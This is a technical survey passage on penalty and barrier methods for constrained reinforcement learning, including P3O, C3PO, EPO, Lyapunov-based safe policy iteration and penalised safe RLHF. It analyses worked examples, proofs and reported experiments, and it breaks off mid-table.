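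Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO), which Yongshuai Liu, Jiaxin Ding and Xin Liu published in 2020, uses the logarithmic barrier in reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues call it the work most similar to theirs. They object that it needs a feasible initial policy or a separate recovery phase, that the barrier can cause numerical problems near the budget, and that its solution may differ from that of the constrained problem. The solutions do differ in the example, but the barrier's solution stays within the budget and falls short of the optimum by only 1/t. Milosevic and colleagues also point out this bias and say that barrier methods need either careful tuning or an interior-point scheme, in which t grows during training. Their own algorithm is designed to follow the central path, the curve formed by the solutions as t increases.

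The barrier's error is preferable if a small violation is worse than a small loss of performance. Lowering the budget in advance can make the quadratic penalty safe, but the right margin, 2/κ in the example, depends on the unknown multiplier.

### From all policies to neural networks

The exactness proof requires the constrained optimum to minimise the Lagrangian, and convexity ensures that it does. The proof applies to the linear programme over occupancy measures, which is convex, even though the cost C(π) is not a convex function of the action probabilities. The result carries over to policies because every occupancy measure belongs to some policy. A linear programme has a multiplier whenever it has an optimum, so the result holds even if no policy has a cost strictly below the budget.

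The penalty also allocates the budget correctly between states. In the two-trip example, each unit of harm saves 4 on the first trip and 1 on the second. Any κ above 4 gives p = 0.25 and q = 0, with the optimal cost of 11. Safe policy iteration with a constant auxiliary cost stopped at p = q = 0.125, with a cost of 11.375.

A neural network can usually represent only some policies, and blending the occupancy measures of two of them may give an occupancy measure that the network cannot produce. An original example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a network for the two trips has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1, and sets p = θ² and q = θ(1 − θ). The expected harm is p + q = θ, and the expected cost 12 − 4p − q becomes 12 − θ − 3θ². The best network within the harm budget of 0.25 has θ = 0.25 and an expected cost of 11.5625.

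The value κ = 4.5 is large enough over all policies but not for this network. F is 11.5625 at θ = 0.25 but only 11.375 at θ = 1, where the agent always takes the first short route and incurs four times the permitted harm. This happens because the saving per unit of harm grows with θ. It is 2.5 at the budget and averages 4.75 between there and θ = 1, so its value at the budget underestimates what the agent can gain by far exceeding the budget.

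The proof by Zhang and colleagues fails here. They state their theorem for the parameters of a neural network and assume that the constrained optimum is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point, meaning a feasible point where, for some non-negative multiplier, the slope of the Lagrangian is 0 and complementary slackness holds. They conclude that this point minimises the Lagrangian, which follows in a convex problem but not in general. In the example, θ = 0.25 is a KKT point with a multiplier of 2.5, but the Lagrangian has its maximum there. With κ = 3, which satisfies the theorem's condition, F is 10.25 at θ = 1, so the penalised problem has an infeasible solution.

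Gradient methods may still find the right policy, since they search locally. For any κ above 2.5, θ = 0.25 is a local minimum of F, and an agent that starts within the budget and takes small steps will stop there. But with κ = 4.5, an agent that starts above θ = 0.58 moves to θ = 1. The agent returns to the budget from every starting point only if κ is at least 7. Zhang and colleagues say that P3O accepts any initial policy, but when the policy is a neural network, this also depends on the size of κ.

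For some networks, no finite penalty factor is exact. If a small change in a parameter lowers the cost in proportion to the change, while the harm above the budget grows only with its square, then a small enough overshoot always lowers the cost by more than it adds in penalty. The same happens with a quadratic penalty.

The bound on the overshoot of almost optimal policies is a partial remedy. Suppose the best feasible policy that the network can represent has a cost G higher than that of the best feasible policy overall. The network with the lowest F then exceeds the budget by at most G/(κ − λ⋆), where λ⋆ is the multiplier over all policies. In the example, G is 0.5625 and λ⋆ is 4, so with κ = 10 the overshoot is at most 0.094. A more flexible network with a smaller G has a tighter bound. But the bound applies to the network that minimises F, and training may end at a different one.

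Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) claim less in *CSPO*, a later paper that adds a quadratic penalty to a primal-dual method, so a multiplier still enforces the constraint. They show that the penalty leaves the KKT points of the original problem unchanged and that the method approaches an approximate KKT point, but they don't claim that it finds the best feasible network. They also criticise penalty methods for needing carefully tuned and often large factors. This fits the example, where the required factor rises from 4 to 4.75 or 7 depending on what the designer wants to ensure.

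### A global guarantee for penalised exploration

Wolf and colleagues prove that a penalty method can reach the global optimum despite a nonconvex policy parametrisation, though with a quadratic penalty and under strong assumptions. Their agent has no task reward and has to explore as widely as possible. They express this goal as maximising the entropy of the occupancy measure, and this entropy is highest when the agent spreads its time evenly over states and actions. The constraint can limit any smooth convex function of the occupancy measure, such as the total harm or the distance from an expert's behaviour.

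Entropy is not a sum of rewards along a run, so the Bellman equation doesn't apply. Their algorithm, the Policy Gradient Penalty method, works around this in every iteration:

1. Run the current policy several times and estimate its occupancy measure.
2. For each state and action, compute how much the penalised objective would change if the agent visited that pair slightly more often. This number serves as a temporary reward, or pseudo-reward.
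3. Take one ordinary policy-gradient step with these pseudo-rewards, using the same runs.

For a limit on total harm, the penalty lowers the pseudo-reward by twice the penalty factor times the current overshoot for each unit of harm. This amount acts like a multiplier that the algorithm recomputes in each iteration, and it is zero once the policy is within the limit.

Using the same runs in steps 1 and 3 biases the gradient estimate, because errors in the estimated overshoot are correlated with errors in the policy gradient. Wolf and colleagues show that this bias shrinks as the number of runs per iteration grows. They also bound the error from cutting each run off after a fixed number of steps.

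The proof makes four main assumptions:

- States and actions are finite in number, and the policy is a softmax, which turns a smooth score for each action into a probability.
- Near every parameter setting, different parameters give different occupancy measures, and a small change in the occupancy measure requires only a small change in the parameters. A small move from the current occupancy measure towards the optimal one must also correspond to some nearby setting.
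- The objective and the constraint are smooth. Entropy itself is not smooth where an occupancy is 0, so an appendix replaces it with a smoothed version.
- Strong duality holds. This is weaker than requiring a policy strictly inside the budget.

The second assumption lets the proof use convexity even though the objective is not convex in the parameters. Under this assumption, the agent can always move towards the optimum as if it were adjusting the occupancy measure directly. Wolf and colleagues verify the assumption for a table with a separate score for each state and action, where one action's score in each state is fixed at 0 and the start distribution gives every state positive probability.

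Neural networks generally don't meet this requirement. If a network has more parameters than there are free action probabilities, many nearby parameter settings produce the same policy. A small network can fail the condition about moving towards the optimum, as the network with the single parameter θ does.

Under these assumptions, the algorithm's last policy has an expected entropy within ε of the constrained optimum and an expected violation of at most ε. Standard primal-dual methods have no such guarantee for their last policy. The penalty factor has to grow in proportion to 1/ε, as expected, since a quadratic penalty always leaves some violation. For a multiplier of 4 and an ε of 0.01, the paper's formula gives a factor of about 4,120. In the two-route example, a factor of 800 would be enough to bring both the cost and the harm within 0.01.

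The algorithm needs a lot of data. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it takes on the order of ε⁻² iterations with ε⁻⁴ runs each, or ε⁻⁶ runs in total, so halving ε multiplies the number of runs by 64. Wolf and colleagues think the required number of runs per iteration is probably too pessimistic, and the method worked in their experiments without the theoretical settings.

Over the last 1,000 training epochs of ten runs in a grid world, the penalty method's policies met the constraint to within 0.01 at 92 per cent of the checkpoints, against 51 per cent for a primal-dual method. On a task where the agent has to swing up a pole without moving its cart too far, the figures were 94 and 53 per cent. This task has continuous states and actions, so the theorem does not cover it. Raising the penalty factor in the grid world from 0.005 to 100 increased the training time from about 2,200 to 10,000 epochs.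 Once the factor was large enough for the policy to meet the constraint, raising it further hardly changed the final entropy.

An appendix to the same paper compares quadratic and exact penalties for a wider class of problems with the same hidden convexity. This class includes ordinary CMDPs under suitable parametrisations. The appendix uses a different algorithm, which has access to exact gradients, or to subgradients at kinks.

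| Objective and constraint | Penalty | Order of (sub)gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Quadratic | ε⁻² |
| Not smooth | Quadratic | ε⁻⁶ |
| Not smooth | Exact | ε⁻³ |

A quadratic penalty keeps the problem smooth when the objective and constraint are smooth, which permits a faster method. If they have kinks, the quadratic penalty's smoothness doesn't help, and the exact penalty is better because its penalty factor can stay fixed as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.01, ε⁻⁶ is a million times ε⁻³.

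P3O combines an exact penalty with gradients estimated from sampled runs and a neural network. The convergence theorem for sampled runs covers only the quadratic penalty, and the theorem for the exact penalty assumes exact subgradients.

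## P3O and later penalty algorithms

P3O here means Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization, the 2022 algorithm of Zhang and colleagues. Other papers use the abbreviation differently. For example, *Arm-Constrained Curriculum Learning for Loco-Manipulation of the Wheel-Legged Robot* (2024) uses "Penalized PPO (P3O)" for a loss with a logarithmic barrier, whose solutions stay below the budget.

P3O adds the exact penalty to PPO's loss as a single term, which makes it easy to implement. But the exactness result applies to a problem that the algorithm only approximates, and the proved bound on the approximation error is too loose to be informative at the paper's settings. Later algorithms change where the penalty starts, how it grows or how they scale it, and some of them give up exactness.

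### From the budget to a loss

Let A_D(x,a) be the constraint-cost advantage of action a in state x, meaning the extra future harm from taking a once instead of acting as the current policy π does on average. A_R is the same for reward. For any new policy π′,

D(π′) − D(π) = E[ A_D(x,a) ] / (1 − γ),

where the states and actions come from runs of π′, and step t has a weight proportional to γᵗ. Each advantage is the constraint cost of one step, plus γ times π's harm to come from the next state, minus π's harm to come from the current state. When one adds these up along a run, the intermediate terms cancel. Only the total harm under π′ and −D(π) remain.

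With π_k as the current policy, the budget D(π′) ≤ d therefore becomes

E[ A_D ] + (1 − γ)( D(π_k) − d ) ≤ 0.

The recorded actions come from π_k, so P3O multiplies each advantage by the importance ratio r = π′(a|x)/π_k(a|x). An action that the new policy takes with probability 0.3 and the old one took with probability 0.2 counts 1.5 times. Replacing the constraint by its positive part gives the loss

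−E[ r·A_R ] + κ · max{ 0, E[ r·A_D ] + (1 − γ)( D(π_k) − d ) }.

The reward and harm terms both include the factor 1 − γ, so the threshold for κ is still the multiplier of the original problem. With several constraints, the loss has one such penalty for each.

The states in this formula still come from the new policy, which has not produced any data yet. Zhang and colleagues replace them with the states that π_k visited. This ignores how a change in one state affects the frequency of later states. Suppose an agent enters a room with probability 0.5 and, once inside, takes a harmful action with probability 0.5, so its expected harm is 0.25. If both probabilities rise to 0.6, the approximation adds the effects of the two changes separately and predicts a harm of 0.35. The actual harm is 0.36, so under a budget of 0.35, the new policy violates the constraint but incurs no penalty.

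### Clipping

The approximation is only good for small changes, so P3O clips the ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, as PPO does. According to Thinking Machines' *PPO*, a documentation page, clipping matters most when an algorithm takes several gradient steps on the same data. The reward term uses min{ r·A_R, clip(r)·A_R } and the harm term uses max{ r·A_D, clip(r)·A_D }. Both choices are pessimistic. Changes in the wrong direction count in full, but the loss gives no further credit for making a rewarding action more likely once its ratio passes 1.2, or a harmful action less likely once its ratio falls below 0.8.

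The clipped harm term is never smaller than the unclipped one, so clipping cannot hide a predicted violation, but it can delay the correction. If the agent in the two-route example starts at p = 0.5 with a budget of 0.25 and κ = 20, and minimises the loss fully in every round, the policy moves to 0.4, then to 0.28, and reaches 0.25 only in the third round. The first round stops at p = 0.4 because the ratios of the two routes reach 0.8 and 1.2 there and the harm gradient vanishes, although the penalty is still positive.

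### When the harm gradient acts

Suppose γ is 0.99, the measured harm is 60 and the budget is 50. The violation term is then 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. At the start of the update all ratios are 1 and the average advantage is 0, so the penalty is 20 × 0.1 = 2.

The size of this penalty does not affect the first gradient step, because the violation term is a constant. The gradient is the same whether the measured harm is 51 or 500. The violation term determines when the harm gradient switches off, which here happens when E[ r·A_D ] reaches −0.1 and the predicted harm has fallen by 10. If the measured harm is 40, the violation term is −0.1, and the agent at first trains on reward alone. The harm gradient switches on once E[ r·A_D ] exceeds 0.1, where the predicted harm passes 50.

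The code in OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, omits the factor 1 − γ and adds the full excess of 10 to the average advantage. The harm gradient then switches off only if the predicted harm falls by 1,000, so in practice it stays on for the whole update. At a measured harm of 49, the gradient stays off until the predicted harm rises by 100. The code also does not clip the ratio in the harm term. Results from this version are therefore not strictly results for the published loss.

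### The training loop and the choice of κ

Each round of P3O has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record states, actions, rewards and constraint costs.
2. Compute the discounted totals from each step onwards and estimate the advantages, using one value network for reward and one for each constraint cost.
3. Take gradient steps on the clipped loss. After each one, multiply κ by a number ρ > 1, up to a maximum, and stop early if the policy has moved too far from π_k.
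4. Refit the value networks to the recorded totals.

P3O measures the distance in step 3 by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old action probabilities. In the experiments, an update stops when this divergence reaches 0.01. On the Circle task, where an agent earns reward for moving along a circle but must stay within a narrow strip, each round uses 30 runs of 1,000 steps, so the full training of 10 million steps takes about 333 rounds.

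The schedule for κ is a compromise between two theorems. The penalty is exact only if κ exceeds the unknown multiplier, but the error from using old states grows with κ. While κ is still too small, gradient steps push the policy towards more harm. If the multiplier is 4, κ starts at 1 and ρ is 1.1, this lasts for 15 steps. In their table of settings, Zhang and colleagues instead list a fixed κ of 20, which they combine with normalised advantages. They report stable results over a wide range of κ.

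### What is guaranteed

P3O's exactness theorem applies to the unclipped loss, computed over the new policy's states, and even for that loss it has the gaps described in the previous section. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also distinguishes P3O's exactness result from the sample approximation the algorithm uses.

A second theorem bounds the change in the loss from replacing new states with old ones. For m constraints and a KL divergence of δ, the change is at most

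(1 + κm) · γ · A_max · √(2δ) / (1 − γ),

where A_max is the largest average advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. With κ = 20, one constraint, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and A_max = 1, the bound is about 294.

This bound is far larger than the quantities in the loss. If every state's average advantage lies between −1 and 1, changing the states can alter the reward term by at most 2 and the penalty by at most 2κ, or 42 in total. The theorem's bound is seven times this limit, and is tighter only when δ is below about 0.0002, a fiftieth of the paper's setting. The theorem does support the qualitative point that letting κ grow without limit may also let the error grow. In practice the error may be much smaller than the bound, as it was in the example with the room.

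The theorem also doesn't directly bound the harm. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) quotes a bound on harm from CPO, which applies to updates whose predicted harm is within the budget. With the same numbers, this bound allows a violation of 1,400, even though the discounted total can't exceed 100 if each step has a constraint cost of at most 1.

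The theory does not guarantee that intermediate policies are feasible. P3O can start from an infeasible policy, may need several rounds to correct it, and can exceed the budget again because of approximation error or noise. Its guarantee is weaker than that of safe policy iteration, which keeps every policy within the budget when its value functions are exact.

### Noisy harm estimates

The positive part is sensitive to errors in the measured harm, because they can switch the gradient on or off. The following calculation is original. Suppose the measured harm has a normally distributed error with standard deviation s, drawn afresh in every round, and the policy changes slowly. Near the budget, the harm gradient is then on in only some of the rounds. The policy settles where κ times that fraction equals the multiplier:

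- With a multiplier of 4 and κ = 20, the gradient has to be on in a fifth of the rounds. This happens when the actual harm is 0.84s below the budget.
- With κ = 8, the policy settles at the budget.
- With κ = 5, it settles 0.84s above the budget, even though 5 is large enough for exactness.

The Circle task uses 30 runs per round. If the harm of a single run has a standard deviation of 20, s is about 3.7, and with κ = 20 the policy would stay about 3 units below the budget. The penalty is therefore no longer exact under noise, and a penalty factor more than twice the multiplier keeps the policy below the budget.

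This calculation leaves out the bias that arises because P3O uses the same runs to measure the harm and to estimate the gradient. Wolf and colleagues, whose method has the same bias, note that earlier work on penalties avoided or reduced such bias by assuming noise-free constraints, taking extra samples or averaging over iterations.

### Normalised advantages

Normalising advantages means subtracting their batch mean and dividing by their batch standard deviation. If σ_R and σ_D are the standard deviations for reward and harm, a penalty factor κ on the normalised advantages corresponds to κ·σ_R/σ_D in the original units. With κ = 20 and σ_R = 1, this factor is 200 when σ_D = 0.1 but only 2 when σ_D = 10, which is too small for a multiplier of 4. The same κ can therefore suit tasks with very different units, but the factor in the original units changes from batch to batch and is not guaranteed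 to exceed the multiplier.

The violation term also needs rescaling, but Zhang and colleagues' printed loss leaves it unchanged. As a result, if the violation term is 0.1 and σ_D is 0.5, the harm gradient becomes zero after half the necessary reduction, at a predicted harm of 55. Later rounds can correct this because P3O measures the harm again.

Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, give the correct version, N-P3O. If μ_D is the mean of the harm advantages, its violation term is

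( (1 − γ)( D(π_k) − d ) + μ_D ) / σ_D.

The comparison between versions used a simulated four-legged robot with a limit on joint speed and a budget of 0. Its version of plain P3O normalises the reward advantages but not the harm advantages.

| Version | κ | Reward per episode | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 1 | 25.23 | 61.84 |
| P3O | 10 | 25.19 | 5.16 |
| P3O | 30 | 24.88 | 2.95 |
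| P3O | 60 | 24.71 | 1.28 |
| P3O | 120 | 24.13 | 0.96 |
| N-P3O | 1 | 24.13 | 0.49 |

Harm advantages shrink as violations become rare, which probably explains why plain P3O needed such a large factor. N-P3O worked with the first value Lee and colleagues tried. Its improvement over κ = 120 is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.88 and 1.35 violations, but it saved four rounds of tuning. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) uses the same normalised loss with a separate κ for each constraint, so a designer can still weight some constraints more heavily than others.

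### Several agents

Zhang and colleagues also extend P3O to teams of agents, in an algorithm called MAP3O. The agents share one reward and one constraint cost, but each has only its own observations. In the decentralised version, every agent trains its own policy and value networks on the P3O loss. The networks are recurrent, so they carry forward information from earlier observations. In the centralised version, the agents share a policy network, and the value networks receive all agents' observations during training. Once deployed, each agent still acts only on its own observations.

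The paper does not analyse the constraint separately for teams. In the decentralised version, each agent compares the team's full violation with the predicted effect of its own change. With three agents and a harm budget of 50, a team harm of 60 means that each agent keeps applying its harm gradient until its own change is predicted to reduce harm by 10, so together they may aim for a reduction of 30 when 10 would be enough. If the harm is 40, each agent may use the whole unused budget of 10, and the total could rise to 70. Clipping and early stopping make such large jumps less likely.

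### Central-path PPO

P3O lets a feasible policy use its entire remaining budget, b = d − D(π_k), in a single update. Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization (C3PO), by Milosevic and colleagues, permits only a fixed share w of it. If b is positive, C3PO penalises the part of the predicted increase in harm that exceeds wb. If the policy is over budget, the penalty is the same as in P3O. The two methods are identical when w = 1.

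In the experiments, w is 0.05. With a budget of 50 and a harm of 40, the agent may add 0.5 to the harm in the next update, then 0.475, and so on. The unused budget halves in about 14 updates and approaches 0, so the final policy's harm can be at the budget, whereas a fixed barrier would keep it some distance below.

The rule comes from an earlier algorithm, C-TRPO, whose measure of the distance between policies grows without bound at the budget. Milosevic and colleagues prove that, for updates that raise the harm, a limit on this distance is equivalent to a limit of wb for a suitable w. The update therefore acts like a barrier method whose barrier recedes. They prefer to approach the budget gradually because a neural network that reaches it early may get stuck at a poor local optimum there. They support this with a sketch and experiments, and leave theoretical guarantees for C3PO to future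 work.

They trained C3PO and seven other methods on eight simulated tasks, with five runs of 10 million steps each and a cost limit of 25. The final averages for C3PO and P3O were:

| Task | C3PO reward | C3PO cost | P3O reward | P3O cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3043 | 15.0 | 3122 | 21.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 2458 | 13.3 | 3020 | 27.0 |
| Humanoid | 5389 | 1.2 | 5492 | 4.2 |
| Hopper | 1674 | 9.9 | 1633 | 14.6 |
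| CarButton | 2.3 | 53.4 | 0.2 | 40.9 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 | 37.9 | 5.7 | 17.1 |
| RacecarCircle | 25.9 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 13.1 |
| PointPush | 4.5 | 20.2 | 0.7 | 14.1 |

Milosevic and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that C3PO consistently earns more reward than earlier PPO-style penalty methods and keeps to the constraints more strictly. In their table, C3PO and P3O each exceeded the limit on two tasks, C3PO by more. Of the five tasks where both were feasible, C3PO earned more reward on three, with by far the largest difference on RacecarCircle, and P3O earned slightly more on two. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of w, because C3PO used a scheduled κ with a value of 30 while P3O used its authors' recommended settings.

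### Penalties with other shapes

Gao and colleagues object that P3O's penalty is too weak for large violations and has no gradient just inside the budget. Their algorithm, Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization (EPO), uses the penalty

( αF⁺ + (1 − α)(F⁺)² ) / μ,

where F⁺ is the positive part of the normalised violation and 1/μ has the role of κ. Two networks learn a linear and a quadratic measure of the violation. The weight α follows a fixed rule: it is 1 for violations up to 0.5, 0.5 for violations between 0.5 and 1, and 0 beyond that. Large violations therefore have a steeper penalty than under P3O, and small ones keep the linear penalty.

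For α = 1, Gao and colleagues prove exactness under the correct, strict condition that 1/μ is larger than the multiplier. Their main theorem instead lets μ fall to 0 and assumes that the agent finds the global optimum for every μ. But their error bound for replacing the states grows in proportion to 1/μ, which is the growth that Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

The practical version of EPO is not exact. It replaces F⁺ with log(1 + e^F), a smooth function that is positive even within the budget, and multiplies the penalty by e^F, which it treats as a constant when computing gradients. In the two-route example, with F = p − 0.25, the policy settles at p = 0.57 for 1/μ = 5, at 0.25 for 1/μ = 8 and at 0 for 1/μ = 20. Only 1/μ = 8 gives the right answer, and the designer would have to know the multiplier to find it. Gao and colleagues claim only that this version converges to the feasible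 region.

The EPO experiments covered four navigation and four locomotion tasks, with three runs each. On navigation tasks with an infeasible start, EPO reduced harm faster than P3O, and in an ablation on one of these tasks, the combined penalty did better than the linear or quadratic one alone. A Lagrangian version of PPO earned more reward on two locomotion tasks, but its harm oscillated widely. The results fit the claim that P3O recovers slowly, though weak penalties may not be the only reason. With κ = 20 and normalised advantages, the harm gradient already tends to dominate the reward gradient, while clipping and early stopping limit the size of each update.

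*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also smooths the kink. Its penalty is x for a violation x ≥ 0 and α(e^(x/α) − 1) for x < 0, where α is a positive constant. The negative values reward the agent for staying below the budget, but the incentive to go lower fades as x falls. The solution therefore sits α ln(κ/λ) below the budget, where λ is the multiplier. With α = 0.1 and κ = 20, the two-route policy settles at p = 0.09 and a cost of about 5.64, compared with 5 at the optimum. The margin may be worth the higher cost when measurements are noisy.

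*e-COP* (2024) adapts the approach to tasks with a fixed number of steps and combines the positive part with a quadratic term. Its proof of equivalence has the same gap for neural networks as P3O's.

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022), a later paper from the P3O group, applies an exact penalty in every state. The penalty factor must then exceed the Lagrange multiplier of every state, and this multiplier may tend to infinity in critically dangerous states. The paper therefore uses the penalised policy only to propose an action, which a second stage projects onto the safe set.

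### Positive-part penalties for language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning on a reward model that predicts human preferences. To limit harmful answers, some add a cost model whose score is positive for unsafe answers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) penalises the positive part of the expected cost with a fixed weight. It rejects primal-dual training partly because that method's guarantee covers only the average policy.

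The paper's theoretical bound requires a penalty weight of at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest reward and ε the permitted violation. With a maximum reward of 10 and a permitted violation of 0.01, the weight would have to be at least 1,000. The paper uses a "fixed moderate" weight in practice, so this bound does not certify the trained model. The penalty could still be exact if the moderate weight exceeds the Lagrange multiplier, but the designer would have to show that separately.

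A limit on expected cost also lets safe answers compensate for unsafe ones. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4 and the model meets a limit of 0. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) replaces negative costs with 0 before averaging, which gives 0.5 here. The constraint requires this average to be 0, so the model may not give any unsafe answer. In the paper's experiments, training on expected cost did not make models safe enough, and the rectified version did better.

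No finite penalty is exact for the stricter constraint. The training objective includes a KL term with weight β that keeps the model close to a reference model. For any finite penalty weight λ, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^((R − λC⁺)/β), where R is the answer's reward and C⁺ is the positive part of its cost. If the reference model can produce an unsafe answer, this probability is never 0, though it can be very small. With β = 0.1, λ = 1 and a cost of 1, an unsafe answer is about 22,000 times less likely than a safe one with the same reward and reference probability. The paper's equivalence proof therefore uses a maximum over all multipliers, which is infinite whenever the policy violates the constraint.

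## Experiments by the methods' own authors

The proofs don't establish how close these methods come to the best feasible policy, or how much harm an agent causes while its estimates are still wrong. Chow and colleagues tested the Lyapunov methods in simulation in 2018 and 2019, and Zhang and colleagues tested P3O in 2022. The authors' own methods did best in most of these tests, but the authors also chose the tasks, tuned the competing methods, and reported most results only as graphs. The evidence is strongest for planning with a known model, and much weaker for safety while an agent is still learning.

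### Planning in a grid

In the 2018 planning task, an agent crosses a grid of 25 by 25 cells from a fixed corner to a goal at a random position on the opposite side. It moves one cell at a time, with a 5 per cent chance of slipping to a random neighbouring cell. Each move lowers the reward by 1, reaching the goal adds 1,000, and each visit to an obstacle adds 1 to the constraint cost. A run lasts up to 200 steps, and the budget for the constraint cost is 5.

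With these numbers, the return mainly measures whether the agent reaches the goal. A detour of 20 moves lowers it by only about 2 per cent, so a "near-optimal" return does not imply a near-optimal route.

Chow and colleagues varied the share of obstacle cells from 0 to 0.5 and averaged 20 trials, with 80 per cent confidence intervals, which are about two thirds as wide as the usual 95 per cent intervals. The comparison included the step-wise and super-martingale surrogates, each solved by policy iteration and value iteration, as well as a Lagrangian method and the linear programme over occupancy measures. Every method started from the policy that minimises harm.

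| Method | Harm | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policy iteration (SPI) | Within budget at every density | Good at every density |
| Safe value iteration (SVI) | Within budget at every density | Near-optimal at low density, worse as density rises |
| Lagrangian | Over budget as density rises | Near-optimal in most settings |
| Surrogates (four versions) | Within budget | Close to that of the starting policy |

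The proofs already guarantee that SPI and SVI stay within the budget here, because the model is known and the first policy is feasible. The result for SPI's return is more informative, since no theorem guarantees that SPI gets close to the optimum. In the example with two trips, it stopped improving after five eighths of the possible gain. It apparently did better in these grids, though a figure for the remaining gap would make the comparison more useful.

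It is also unclear which auxiliary cost SPI used. The linear programme in the algorithm's listing would assign all the slack to a cell the agent rarely reaches, which would leave the policy little room to improve elsewhere. SPI's good returns therefore suggest that the experiment used the constant auxiliary cost, but the description of the experiment does not confirm this.

Chow and colleagues attribute both SVI's decline and the Lagrangian method's violations to numerical problems, but both could also occur with exact arithmetic. SVI is not guaranteed to improve its policies. The Lagrangian method's dynamic programming returns a deterministic policy, which can exceed the budget even at the correct multiplier. More obstacles make the budget bind more often, so violations of this kind would also increase with obstacle density.

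The step-wise surrogate probably failed because in some cells no action meets its limit of 0.025. If a slip is equally likely to lead to each of the four neighbours, a cell with three obstacles next to it has a risk of at least 0.0375 whatever the agent does. With randomly placed obstacles, about 8 per cent of interior cells have three or more neighbouring obstacles at an obstacle density of 0.3, and about 31 per cent do at 0.5.

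### Computing time

Chow and colleagues report an average of 25 seconds per iteration for both safe algorithms on a 60-by-60 grid. The total times below are calculated from this average and the number of iterations.

| Method | Iterations | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| SPI | 60 | 1,500 seconds (25 minutes) |
| SVI | about 200 | 5,000 seconds (83 minutes) |
| Linear programme over occupancy measures | – | over 9,500 seconds (158 minutes) |

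SPI was therefore about six times as fast as the linear programme, and SVI about twice as fast. These speedups are much smaller than expected from the theoretical operation counts. For 3,600 cells and four actions, ignoring constant factors, SPI should need about 240 times fewer operations, and SVI about 72 times fewer.

The software probably accounts for much of the difference. In each iteration, the safe algorithms called a general-purpose SciPy solver for 3,600 tiny problems, each with only four action probabilities to choose. A simple loop over single actions and pairs of actions would solve such a problem exactly. The large linear programme may also have been slower than necessary, since a solver can exploit the fact that each cell connects to only four others. SPI was faster in this implementation, but better code could raise or lower the ratio of six.

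One NIPS reviewer called the experiments "very small scale". After reading the authors' reply, another still thought the algorithms needed a great deal of computation, even for a grid world.

### Learning without a model

Chow and colleagues tested the neural-network versions, safe DPI and safe DQN, on the same grid. The agent observed either its location or an image of the whole map, and the budget was either 1 or 5, which made four variants. They compared the two safe algorithms with unconstrained and Lagrangian versions of both. They chose the Lagrange multiplier by an extensive grid search, and in an appendix they tried learning it by gradient ascent, with similar or worse results.

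Safe DPI and safe DQN achieved good returns, sometimes similar to those of the unconstrained algorithms. The Lagrangian versions often had lower returns, were more likely to exceed the budget during training, and depended heavily on their starting conditions. In the variant with location observations and a budget of 5, the Lagrangian method did not stay safe throughout training.

The grid search gave the Lagrangian method an advantage in this comparison by letting it try many multipliers, which an agent learning on a real machine could not safely do. But the search could also hurt the method, because there may be no fixed multiplier that gives the right amount of harm, as in the two-route example.

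Chow and colleagues started every algorithm from a randomised policy to make the tasks harder. At the standard obstacle density of 0.3, an agent that wandered at random over the whole grid would visit an obstacle on about 30 per cent of its steps, or about 30 times in a 100-step training episode. This is six times the larger budget. The actual number may have been lower because the agent begins in a safe area, but the feasibility theorem does not cover this kind of starting policy.

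Chow and colleagues report that once a safe algorithm had found a safe policy, all its later policies remained safe. Training lasted about 20,000 episodes and the baseline changed every 50, so this result covers several hundred baseline changes. It is evidence that the networks' errors did not build up in this grid.

The claim does not cover the harm the agent causes before it finds a safe policy. If the agent takes 1,000 episodes to find one and averages 15 obstacle visits per episode against a budget of 5, it makes 10,000 visits over budget before the claim applies.

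Averaging over several training runs can also make learning look safer than it is. If half of the runs have a policy with a harm of 2 and half have a policy with a harm of 7, the average curve is at 4.5, below the budget of 5, even though half of the agents exceed it.

### Simulated robots with continuous actions

The 2019 experiments used four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The tasks involved a half-cheetah (a running robot with two legs), a point (a simple moving mass) and an ant (a robot with four legs).

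| Task | Goal | Constraint cost | Steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | Run fast | 1 per step at a speed above 1 | 200 | 50 |
| Point-Circle | Follow a wide circle | 1 per step outside a narrow strip | 65 | 7 |
| Point-Gather | Collect apples | 1 per bomb collected | 15 | 4 with DDPG, 2 with PPO |
| Ant-Gather | Collect apples | 1 per bomb collected | up to 500 | 10 with DDPG, 5 with PPO |

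These limits are fairly loose as definitions of safety. The cheetah is allowed to break its speed limit on a quarter of its steps. Ant-Gather has only eight bombs, so if a bomb disappears once the ant collects it, no policy can exceed the DDPG limit of 10, and that constraint has no effect.

Chow and colleagues tested both methods, projecting either the policy parameters or the action, with DDPG and PPO. They compared them with unconstrained DDPG and PPO and with a Lagrangian method whose initial multiplier they tuned. Each curve is an average over ten random seeds.

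Instead of the original CPO, they ran their own parameter projection with PPO, which lacks CPO's line search. They did this to save computation and to compare methods that can all train by ordinary backpropagation. But the line search is one of CPO's protections against constraint violations, so the results do not show that the Lyapunov methods are safer than CPO itself.

The unconstrained agents exceeded the limits, and the Lagrangian method tended to fluctuate around them. The Lyapunov methods soon brought harm below the limit and kept it there. An appendix compares the Lagrangian method with the Lyapunov methods task by task:

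| Task | Lagrangian with DDPG | Lagrangian with PPO |
|---|---|---|
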